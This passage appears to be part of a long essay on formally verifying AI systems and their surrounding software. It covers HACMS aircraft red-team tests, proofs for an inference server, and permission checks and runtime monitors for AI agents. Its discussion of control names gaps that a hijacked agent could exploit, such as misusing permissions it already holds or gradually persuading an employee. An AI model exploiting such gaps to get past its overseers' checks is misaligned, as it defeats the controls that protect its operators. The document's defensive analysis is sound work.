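Dalrymple and colleagues draw on an earlier list of fifteen principles for verifying AI systems. The principles address five difficulties: modelling the system's environment, writing the specification, modelling the learned component, computing the proof, and designing the system for proof from the start. AI provers help most with computing the proof. Learned models differ most from the software in the historical record in the other four areas.

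Programmers write code in parts, each with a purpose, so a team can specify and prove one function at a time. Training doesn't divide a network into parts with stated purposes. There may be no small core to isolate either, because the abilities that matter could be spread across the weights.

Engineers can sometimes avoid specifying the network by specifying the whole machine. Nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, but a car's safe stopping distance is easy to calculate. At 20 metres per second, with a half-second delay and braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs

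20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 8) = 10 + 25 = 35 metres

The vision system then has to report any obstacle within 35 metres, plus a margin, but doesn't have to tell a pedestrian from a bin. That requirement is much simpler, although someone still has to establish that the network detects obstacles in rain, in glare and at night.

A stable interface helps less with AI than it did at Amazon. A chatbot's outer interface takes in text and returns text, but it specifies almost nothing about which text should come out. Retraining can also change every weight at once, so a proof about the old weights may leave nothing to reuse. A gatekeeper avoids this problem, because the tank's proof holds whichever network chooses when to heat. But the verifier has to check actions for as long as the system runs, so each check must be fast.

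The biggest difference is that seL4's proof ends at the processor, while a proof about harm has to cover what people do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour as the tank model treats heat, by allowing a range of responses and proving safety for all of them. If the model allows readers to do anything at all, some reader will misuse even a soup recipe, and the verifier has to reject every answer. If it allows only sensible behaviour, the guarantee fails when somebody isn't sensible. Choosing a range between these extremes requires knowing how people behave, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

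### Verified programs in place of networks

Engineers can't restructure a trained network as freely as code, but they may be able to replace it. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) proposes using powerful networks to write verified programs, then deploying those programs instead of the networks. It reports success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean for generating code with a proof. AI has since verified much larger programs.

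The historical record best supports this plan, because it produces conventional software that engineers can design to be proved correct. But it has the same specification problem that let an empty list pass as a verified answer to Bursuc and colleagues' sorting task.

Hatfield-Dodds expects explicitly coded programs to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He is happy to use explicit code where it works better, but he thinks there will always be cases that need some other form of safety. The ACAS Xu networks are easy to replace because they imitate tables that engineers had already computed, but nobody has written an ordinary program that can discuss a legal contract as well as a language model can.

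Tegmark conjectures that as networks become more intelligent, people will be able to extract a larger share of the networks' knowledge as code. If he is right, more capable AI could be easier to control. Success rates on programming tasks are weak evidence for his conjecture, since a network can write a good sorting routine without turning any of its other knowledge into a program. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. The rules are easy to verify, but people want the AI for its strategy.

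Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that replacing agents with tools would be stable. Somebody could turn a tool into an agent by asking it in a loop which action would be best and having it reply with commands for a robot. Verifying every program in that loop would not verify the choice of action.

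## Verifying the conventional software around an AI model

Engineers who can't prove that an AI system will choose good actions can still control which of its actions take effect. The code that does this is conventional software, and so is the code that runs the model and keeps customers' data separate from each other's. This code is more like the software that has been formally verified successfully in the past than any other verification target in AI. The closest precedent is HACMS, the DARPA programme that put verified software on aircraft and had a team of professionals attack them.

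### The HACMS aircraft

Two of the programme's vehicles were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), the attackers, known as the red team, had six weeks at a time, could read all the documents and source code, and had to attack remotely. The programme assumed that the hardware was correct.

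Before the researchers changed anything, the red team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. It could take over the quadcopter in flight and lock out the operator.

The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in Ivory, a language designed to prevent memory errors. The new system had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code, and the researchers proved that:

- It has no memory errors.
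- It ignores any message that is malformed or comes from an unauthenticated sender.
- Any valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually gets to the motor controller and takes effect.

The red team tried again for six weeks and couldn't break in. The verified properties don't guarantee that the aircraft flies well, and jamming can still stop messages from arriving.

The next test was harder. Real aircraft contain software that nobody is going to rewrite, so the researchers added an unverified camera program running on Linux and used seL4 to separate it from the critical code on the same computer. This time the red team started with full control of the Linux partition, as if an earlier attack had succeeded. It destroyed the quadcopter's camera program during a flight but never got out of the partition, and the flight functions kept working. The same approach worked on the helicopter,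 whose safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

The first result can't be credited to the proofs alone, because the original quadcopter had no security and adding authentication might have been enough to stop the takeover. The attack from inside Linux is better evidence because it tested the kernel's isolation directly, but nobody gave the red team the same design with an unverified kernel for comparison. Klein and colleagues say the result doesn't prove security, but they take it as a sign that the scenario was realistic.

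An AI agent could take the place of the camera program. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the general method as enforcing security through architectural constraints that can't be bypassed. These constraints would hold even if the agent were completely hostile. But isolation doesn't check what the agent sends through channels it is allowed to use. If the flight software had relied on the camera's pictures, a hijacked camera program could have sent it false ones.

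Fisher and colleagues hoped that military contracts would start to require proofs. Fisher reports in *Formal Methods at Scale* that the programme influenced a US defence act, but the act only told the Department of Defense to study formal methods.

### Keystone and the inference server

An inference server is the program that runs a model and answers users' requests. The Keystone project aims to prove that a fast server computes the same function as the mathematical definition of the transformer.

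A server that followed the definition literally would be very slow, because it would process the whole text again for each new token. To write 1,000 tokens, it would have to process about

1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 tokens

A practical server stores intermediate results and processes each token once. In the usual kind of language model, this is valid because a token's results depend only on that token and the ones before it. Donaldson names three further optimisations that the proof would have to cover:

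- Paged attention stores the intermediate results in small blocks scattered through memory, with a table showing where each block is. A wrong entry could bring another user's text into the calculation.
- Prefix caching reuses results when two requests begin with the same text. The server must never mistake two different openings for the same one.
- Continuous batching lets requests join and leave a shared batch as they start and finish, so the processor stays busy. The server must not mix up their results.

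Let w be the model's weights, p one user's prompt, r everybody else's requests, and f the function that defines the transformer. The goal is to prove that for all w, p and r,

server(w, p, r) = f(w, p)

Servers often choose among likely tokens at random, in which case the random numbers would be a further input on both sides.

The right-hand side doesn't contain r, so other people's requests can't affect the content of a user's answer or be revealed by it. A proof that the server is correct would therefore also establish much of the isolation between users.

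Rounding complicates this, because the order in which a server adds numbers may depend on which requests share a batch. If the theorem allows a small tolerance, r can affect the result slightly. When two possible tokens have almost equal scores, that may change which one the server picks, and then the rest of the answer can change too.

The theorem also doesn't cover how long an answer takes. With prefix caching, a request may finish sooner if somebody else has recently sent one with the same opening, so the delay can reveal something about another user. Separate caches for each customer would prevent this but save less computation.

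In *The Prover Is the Judge*, engineers tested AI-written cryptographic code for timing leaks, which the correctness proofs didn't cover. The AI agents had to revise the code until two timing tools found no problem. Passing these tests is a weaker guarantee than a proof, but it gave the agents a definite target.

A server could satisfy a theorem about its answers and still fail to answer. Donaldson counts attacks that make a server unavailable among the main dangers, so the team would need to prove separately that requests finish.

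The proof would hold for all possible weights w, including weights that produce bad advice or that an attacker has altered. Protecting the weights from tampering and judging the model's answers therefore require work beyond the proof.

The software around an AI model has plenty of ordinary faults that verification could prevent. SecWest, a security conference, lists a talk on memory errors in several widely used inference programs. These programs load model files made by other people, and a file can pass the basic checks even if some of its values conflict. For example, it might describe a table with a million entries but contain only half a million. A program that relies on the description will read past the end of the data, as OpenSSL did in Heartbleed.

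Keystone has only recently begun, so there are no results to judge. One difficulty may be the amount of software underneath the server. A commenter on the LessWrong post *a system overview for near term low trust ии compute* discusses a related goal, rerunning AI computations and getting exactly the same bits. The commenter points out that vendors don't publish much of the necessary code and that any update can break the match, but accepts that people have achieved exact matches for one model's inference. This is only a comment, but Keystone faces a similar choice between trusting vendors' routines and replacing them.

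The team also cannot reuse the isolation from HACMS unchanged. Inference servers typically use many cores and a GPU that can write directly to memory, but seL4's proof covers only one core and would have to assume that the GPU writes only where it should.

### Permission checks for agents

In its 2026 call for proposals, Ammann's team at ARIA suggests two verified components for AI agents. Both are ideas for applicants to build.

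One is a path that all of the model's output must follow, including text and commands to tools. Each output must pass a series of checks, and the proof would show that no output can bypass them. According to the call, existing products such as NeMo Guardrails run such checks but lack that proof. The call describes the guarantee as "structural" because it doesn't cover whether the checks make the right decisions.

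Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model produces 1,000 harmful outputs. A programming mistake lets 5% of them avoid the filter, and the filter misses 1% of the rest. Then

50 + 1% × 950 = 59.5

so about 60 get out. A proof that every output goes through the filter would cut this to 10. That is a large improvement, but reducing it further requires a better filter, which may itself be a learned model.

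The other component would give agents capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each permit a particular action, such as reading one folder. An agent could do only what its tokens allow. If it started a helper, it could pass on its own permissions or narrower ones, but never wider ones. Write A₀ for the first agent's permissions, A₁ for its helper's, and so on. Then

Aₙ ⊆ … ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀

so no chain of helpers can gain permissions that the first agent lacked. The call assumes that an attacker may already control the agent, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the agent's intentions.

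A hijacked agent can still misuse the permissions it has. If it is allowed to read payroll files and send email, it can email those files to somebody. Giving the two permissions to different agents won't help if those agents can exchange messages. Somebody has to decide which combinations of permissions are dangerous and include them in the specification.

Amazon's authorization engine shows that a team can verify permission decisions at very large scale, and developers could use a policy language such as Cedar to decide agents' permissions too. The layer between the agent and its tools is the newer problem, and ARIA's call identifies it as the main gap above seL4. That layer is much easier to specify when the tools are narrow. For example, permission to run one monthly report is easy to understand, but an agent allowed to run any program on a computer can access almost everything the computer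 can reach.

Configuration is another weak point. Anthropic blamed misconfiguration for its 2026 breaches, and ARIA's call excludes misconfiguration from the attacks it expects proofs to eliminate. seL4 offers a partial solution. Its security proofs make assumptions about how a system assigns access, and Klein and colleagues say engineers can check these assumptions in the proof assistant for each system they build. This check can show that a configuration follows the stated rules, but not whether those rules let an agent reach the wrong machine.

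The code itself is becoming cheap to produce. *The Prover Is the Judge* reports that three components, two for exchanging keys and one for remote login, took about 16 hours of human supervision and €150 in fees. But the proofs showed only that these components were free of run-time errors. Agents also wrote larger networking components, but none has a proof that it is secure or follows its protocol correctly. A permission system would need more than a proof that it has no run-time errors, because it could grant the wrong permission without crashing.

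### A monitor that takes over

The gatekeeper on the chemical tank is a simple case of runtime assurance, in which a monitor transfers control from a complicated controller to a fallback when the system nears a limit. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the fallback and the switch, but not the complicated controller.

HACMS used this idea in its last phase. A verified program called a geofence kept the helicopter inside a set area by overriding its other software, and seL4 protected the geofence from tampering. In the final demonstration, neither malware installed by a maintenance worker nor malware hidden in a camera could make the helicopter leave the area.

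A simplified drone shows how the proof works. A neural network flies the drone, and the fallback brakes and hovers. Suppose that:

- The drone never flies faster than 15 metres per second.
- The monitor checks its position every 0.1 seconds.
- The fallback takes 0.2 seconds to respond, then slows the drone by at least 5 metres per second every second.

In the worst case, the drone is flying straight at the fence and crosses the safety threshold just after a check. Before it stops, it travels

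15 × 0.1 + 15 × 0.2 + 15² / (2 × 5) = 1.5 + 3 + 22.5 = 27 metres

If the position reading can be wrong by 3 metres, the monitor must switch to the fallback whenever the reading puts the drone 30 metres or less from the fence. The drone then always stops inside the fence, whatever the neural network does.

The guarantee depends on the assumed braking and timing. If wind reduced the braking to 4 metres per second every second, the drone could stop 5.6 metres outside the fence. If the monitor ran a second late, the drone could overshoot by up to 15 metres. A separate analysis described in the seL4 white paper helps with lateness by giving a known maximum time for every kernel operation in a suitably configured system, but engineers still have to calculate how long the monitor and fallback take.

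A fallback must also be safe when it takes over. The HACMS researchers verified the helicopter's method for detecting whether it was on the ground, presumably because some actions, such as stopping the rotors, are safe only on the ground.

Some limits on software agents fit this pattern well. A monitor can add up an agent's payments and refuse any that would take the day's total above £10,000. The condition is precise, the monitor can check it before the money moves, and refusing leaves the account unchanged. A monitor can't reliably stop an agent from gradually persuading an employee to do something harmful, because nobody can define the point at which the conversation becomes dangerous or be sure of detecting it in time.

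### How well the components meet the four conditions

| Component | Small core | Crisp specification | Stable interface | High cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference server | Doubtful, because it relies on large vendor libraries | Yes, once somebody settles the rounding | Yes outside, but hardware and optimisations change often | Yes, as more services depend on it |
| Isolation between users | Yes on separate machines; harder on a shared GPU | Yes for data; harder for timing | Depends on how users share the hardware | Yes, if users send confidential data |
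| Permission checks | Yes | Yes for the mechanism; customers must supply the policy | Yes, if the tools are narrow | Depends on what the agent can reach |
| Monitor and fallback | Yes | Only for limits that the system can measure | Yes, even if the learned controller changes | Yes for vehicles and machinery |

Engineers can also design all four components from the start to be easier to prove correct, as Fisher and colleagues advise. A new permission checker or monitor can be small enough to replace if the proof goes badly.

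The inference server is the hardest of the four to keep verified, because its developers will keep trying to make it faster. But a new optimisation doesn't change f, so only the proof would need repair. The theorem would also cover a retrained model of the same design, because it holds for all weights. A model with a different architecture would need a new definition of f and new proofs for whatever depends on it.

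## Earlier forecasts about verification and today's

Computer scientists have been making forecasts about program verification since the 1970s, and we can now check some of them. The best-known sceptics were wrong about what people could prove, but for decades they were nearly right about how rarely people would try. Most of today's forecasts are about how widely engineers will use proof, and hardly any are about the behaviour of AI models.

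### The 1979 case against verification

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that verification was "bound to fail". Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it and use the result. Program proofs would be too long and dull for anyone to do that, so people would have to accept them on blind faith.

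They were right that nobody would read such proofs, but people can rely on a proof checker instead and still argue about the theorem statement. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, accept that proofs and programs are social products but see no conflict with formal verification.

De Millo and colleagues also thought fully automatic verification was impossible. They imagined a programmer who gives a verifier a 300-line program and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof. In reality, they said, the message would always be "NOT VERIFIED", because any large program is imperfect. CryptoProver now does roughly what they ruled out in about half a day, although people first have to write the contracts. Even their guess about proof length was reasonable, at 67 lines of proof per line of program, compared with 23 for seL4.

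Their best-known argument was that programs change, and that a proof might not carry over even to a program that differed by one line. Taken literally, this was wrong. Re-verifying seL4 after the team added reply capabilities took about one person-year, rather than another twenty. But a person-year is still a lot for one feature, and the work of re-verifying changed programs has continued to discourage people. Inc. Russia reports that Apple verified a cryptographic library but has to be conservative about updating it because the audits take so long.

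The paper's forecast about what was possible had failed by 2009 at the latest, when the seL4 team finished its proof, but its forecast about ordinary practice held for more than forty years. Leslie Lamport, who replied to the paper at the time, explains part of the difference in a later comment on his *Letter to the Editor*. He thinks the paper made excellent observations but set up a choice between sensible engineering with no verification and a completely unrealistic kind of verification. Most of the successful projects did something in between, such as verifying a kernel but not the applications.

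A less famous argument in the paper still holds up well. De Millo and colleagues said that a proof has value only if people derive the program and the specification independently. Otherwise, both can contain the same misunderstanding. If the agent that swapped two fields in its SSH keys had also written a specification for them, it could have swapped the fields there too.

### Hoare's explanation of reliable software

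In 1996 most software worked fairly well, and almost none of it had been proved correct. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) admitted that researchers like him had predicted software would be much less reliable. He attributed its reliability to good management, testing, debugging and over-engineering, such as checking again for an error that other code should already have caught.

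His account of debugging compares bugs to two populations of mosquitoes. The vicious ones bite at once, so programmers find and swat them. The gentle ones hardly ever bite. Hoare supposed that a mature system still yields 100 new bugs a year, each so rare that it would show up about once in 5,000 years. The system must then contain about

100 × 5,000 = 500,000 bugs

Fixing 100 bugs a year for a thousand years would remove only 100,000 of the 500,000, or 20%. Hoare concluded that after a certain point it is better to leave such bugs alone.

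This explains accidents much better than attacks, because an attacker doesn't have to wait 5,000 years for the circumstances that trigger a bug. If, hypothetically, one in a thousand of those bugs offered a way in, the system would have 500 ways in. Regehr, one of the creators of Csmith, revisited Hoare's paper after sixteen years and found that computers still mostly worked but that security had become software's critical weakness. He knew of no better solution than full formal verification of security properties. AI that searches for flaws makes rarely triggered bugs even more dangerous.

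Hoare's evidence on safety also needs an update. He cited an analysis that attributed only ten or so deaths to software errors. The two 737 MAX crashes have since killed 346 people, but they count only if software can be in error while doing what its designers specified.

His advice to concentrate proof on the most critical areas, such as coordination between processes and recovery from partial failures, had mixed results. Researchers verified protocols for distributed systems, but by Fonseca and colleagues' figures, only about 2% of reported bugs were in the protocols.

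Hoare observed more broadly that ideas from research on proof reach programmers indirectly, through programming languages and everyday practice. One of his most striking examples is structured programming, in which programmers avoid instructions that jump to another part of the program. He also cites type checking, and Rust's rules against memory errors are a more recent example. About twenty years after Hoare, Cook found that systems had grown far larger and formal methods still hadn't become common. If Hoare was right that these ideas spread indirectly, counting proofs understates the influence of the research behind them.

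### The verifying compiler

Hoare was more ambitious in 2003. Hoare, in *The Verifying Compiler*, proposed a compiler that would check a program's correctness before anyone ran it. He thought a challenge of this kind might take as much as a thousand person-years over ten years or more. Unusually for a forecaster, he said what would count as success:

- The compiler would be a standard tool in some widely used set of programming tools.
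- Researchers would have tried it on millions of lines of open-source code and removed thousands of errors.
- Rival tools would check its proofs.

In *The Verifying Compiler, a Grand Challenge for Computing Research*, Hoare (2005) later hoped to finish within fifty years of the original proposal. He noted that only fifteen years remained, which meant finishing by 2020.

By 2020 no such compiler was in general use, so the project missed its deadline. Dafny could already verify programs, but it was a specialist's tool. Even in 2026 Galois calls verified systems "still rare, expensive, and mostly isolated from one another".

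Hoare also looked forward to commercial software with an 80% chance of needing no correction in its first ten years. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of getting through one year without a correction has to be

0.8^(1/10) ≈ 97.8%

Anyone whose computer installs security updates every month can judge how far away that is.

However, several parts of Hoare's proposal arrived a few years late. Anthropic and Theorem's work on 123 open-source libraries resembles his trial on open-source code, and rival kernels now check important Lean proofs. His list of other challenges also shows that a missed deadline doesn't prove a goal impossible. He described professional-level Go as too difficult for now and automatic translation from Russian as a failure of the 1960s, and machine learning has since achieved both.

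He thought industry was unlikely to achieve it, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google DeepMind produced some of the most important recent results. He correctly identified the main risk, that existing code and languages would be too messy. His long-term answer was to start again with a language designed for verification, and Amazon's engineers did this when they rewrote their authorization engine in Dafny.

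In 2020 Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol asked 130 specialists 30 questions about the past, present and future of formal methods. The sample is large for such a small field, but it probably underrepresents people who agree with De Millo and colleagues, since they would be unlikely to specialise in formal methods. The specialists also answered before language models could write substantial proofs, so their views on how much work proofs take are out of date.

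### Kleppmann and the start-ups

In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream "in the foreseeable future". He also expected proof writing to become fully automatic within a few years. He thought programmers might eventually not look at AI-written code, just as they don't look at the machine code from a compiler.

Kleppmann's forecast about the price of proofs did well within a year, but forecasts of adoption like his have been wrong before. He expects culture to be the remaining obstacle, though he also mentions that users bear much of the cost of bugs, which is a harder obstacle to remove. Cheap proofs reduce what a developer spends without giving the developer any more of the benefit.

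*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) gives a reason developers might want proofs anyway. Hickey says one person can safely direct many AI agents only if something reliable checks their work, so verification saves the developer time. In five weeks of evenings and weekends, using consumer AI subscriptions, he and his agents built a compiler, a small operating program and a chip design, which he submitted for manufacture. The agents' mathematical claims had to pass Lean's kernel, and he reviewed no proofs himself.

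This is encouraging, but Hickey is a formal-methods specialist and claims only to have shown that it can be done. In the first version of the chip he submitted, 288 of the 902 one-bit memory cells came from designs checked in Lean. Agents wrote the code for the other 614 directly. If most programmers find that proofs speed up their agents, the problem of who pays for bugs will matter much less.

The start-ups are even more confident. Clark Barrett, a co-founder of &Truth, told Metz that the methods behind recent mathematical results can also verify software. Axiom's chief executive calls code verification "probably the next frontier" in The Indian Express's *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026). Axiom had just raised another $200 million, which shows that investors take the forecast seriously, though it doesn't make the forecast more accurate.

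Soni reports in *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* that DIII-D, an American fusion laboratory and Harmonic customer, said Harmonic's system had rebuilt part of its reactor-control software in four hours. The laboratory supplied one research paper and a 254-word prompt. That is impressively fast, but so short a prompt can't specify much about how a reactor should behave, so the rest had to come from the paper or the AI's own interpretation. Someone at the laboratory still has to decide whether that interpretation is right.

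### Donaldson's split forecast

Donaldson divides the old problem of scale into four parts and expects AI to help with three of them. He is optimistic about proofs for the same reasons as Kleppmann. He is also optimistic about tools, because much of the work is dull engineering, such as making a verifier accept one company's odd dialect of a language, and coding agents are good at that, but he leaves open whether AI will produce tools that last.

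He also expects teams to grow more easily, because AI helps newcomers learn. He had never used Lean before AI helped him complete a sizeable proof in it. But he suspects that people who ask an AI whenever they are stuck will learn less deeply, which would leave fewer experts and many more people who know enough to be useful. That could become a problem if demand grows for experts to review specifications.

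However, Donaldson doubts that AI will change the fundamentals of the algorithms behind automatic verification. Predicting where AI won't help as well as where it will is more informative than predicting general progress, because either prediction could prove wrong. Donaldson has experience in both formal methods and testing, but he also has a stake in the optimistic part of his forecast because his Keystone project depends on it.

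### Wilson's and Buterin's doubts

Will Wilson runs Antithesis, a company that tests software by simulating years of use in a few hours and deliberately causing faults. According to Inc. Russia, he points out that a proof doesn't protect against hardware failures or user mistakes. His company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found further flaws in the verified code.

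This fits what researchers found in Verdi and Chapar, where the protocols were correct but the assumptions about networks and disks were wrong. A simulator that splits up network messages could well have caught Verdi's crash. But Wilson's company, Antithesis, sells testing as an alternative to formal verification. Its press release quotes him as saying that its technology "can solve this problem in a practical way today" (Antithesis, 2026). The company calls its product "verification", although it is a form of testing.

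Inc. Russia reports that Vitalik Buterin, a creator of Ethereum, considers formal verification an important line of defence against cyberattacks but doesn't expect it to solve every problem. This view is hard to score as a forecast because it is hard to imagine evidence against it.

### How to score today's forecasts

Unlike Hoare, none of these people set a precise test with a date. The dates and thresholds below are suggestions, and other reasonable choices would work as well.

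| Forecast | What it concerns | Date | Right if | Wrong if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleppmann: verification goes mainstream | Ordinary software, including code AI writes | End of 2030 | One in ten professional programmers has shipped code that year with a proof of what that program should do | Fewer than one in fifty has |
| Start-ups: AI verifies programs in hours or days | Ordinary software | End of 2027 | Outside customers get unfamiliar programs of 10,000 lines proved within a week, against specifications they have approved | The only examples are ones the companies chose |
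| Donaldson: proofs, tools and teams scale | Ordinary software; Keystone tests it on the software around a model | End of 2027 | Keystone proves a server correct with all three of its planned optimisations | The proof covers only a simplified, slow server |
| Donaldson: the algorithms don't | Automatic verifiers of software, and by extension of networks | End of 2028 | Most of the 209 network problems that α,β-CROWN left unsolved are still open | AI provers settle most of them with proofs that a small checker accepts |
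| Wilson: testing is the practical answer | Ordinary software, including code AI writes | End of 2028 | With equal budgets, testing prevents at least as many failures in use as proof does | Proof prevents clearly more |

Kleppmann's row requires a proof that the particular program does what it should, because otherwise every Rust programmer would count. Wilson's row requires an equal-budget comparison, which nobody has run yet.

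Only the row on algorithms concerns learned models, and even there the properties are narrow. The other rows are easy to misread as being about learned models too. For example, &Truth could verify every program its customers own without proving anything about what a chatbot will say, but "AI-verified software" sounds like a claim about AI, and Barrett, a founder of &Truth, also co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal.

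De Millo and colleagues also discussed programs closer to a learned model in behaviour. One was SYNCHEM, which worked out how to make organic chemicals. People judged it by whether it found a way to make the chemical they wanted, and the three authors couldn't see how anyone would begin to formalise that standard. They also mentioned numerical methods that engineers used to build aeroplanes and drill for oil, although nobody knew why the methods worked. Proofs are now easier to produce, which has weakened their argument about changing programs but doesn't provide a formal standard for a program like SYNCHEM.
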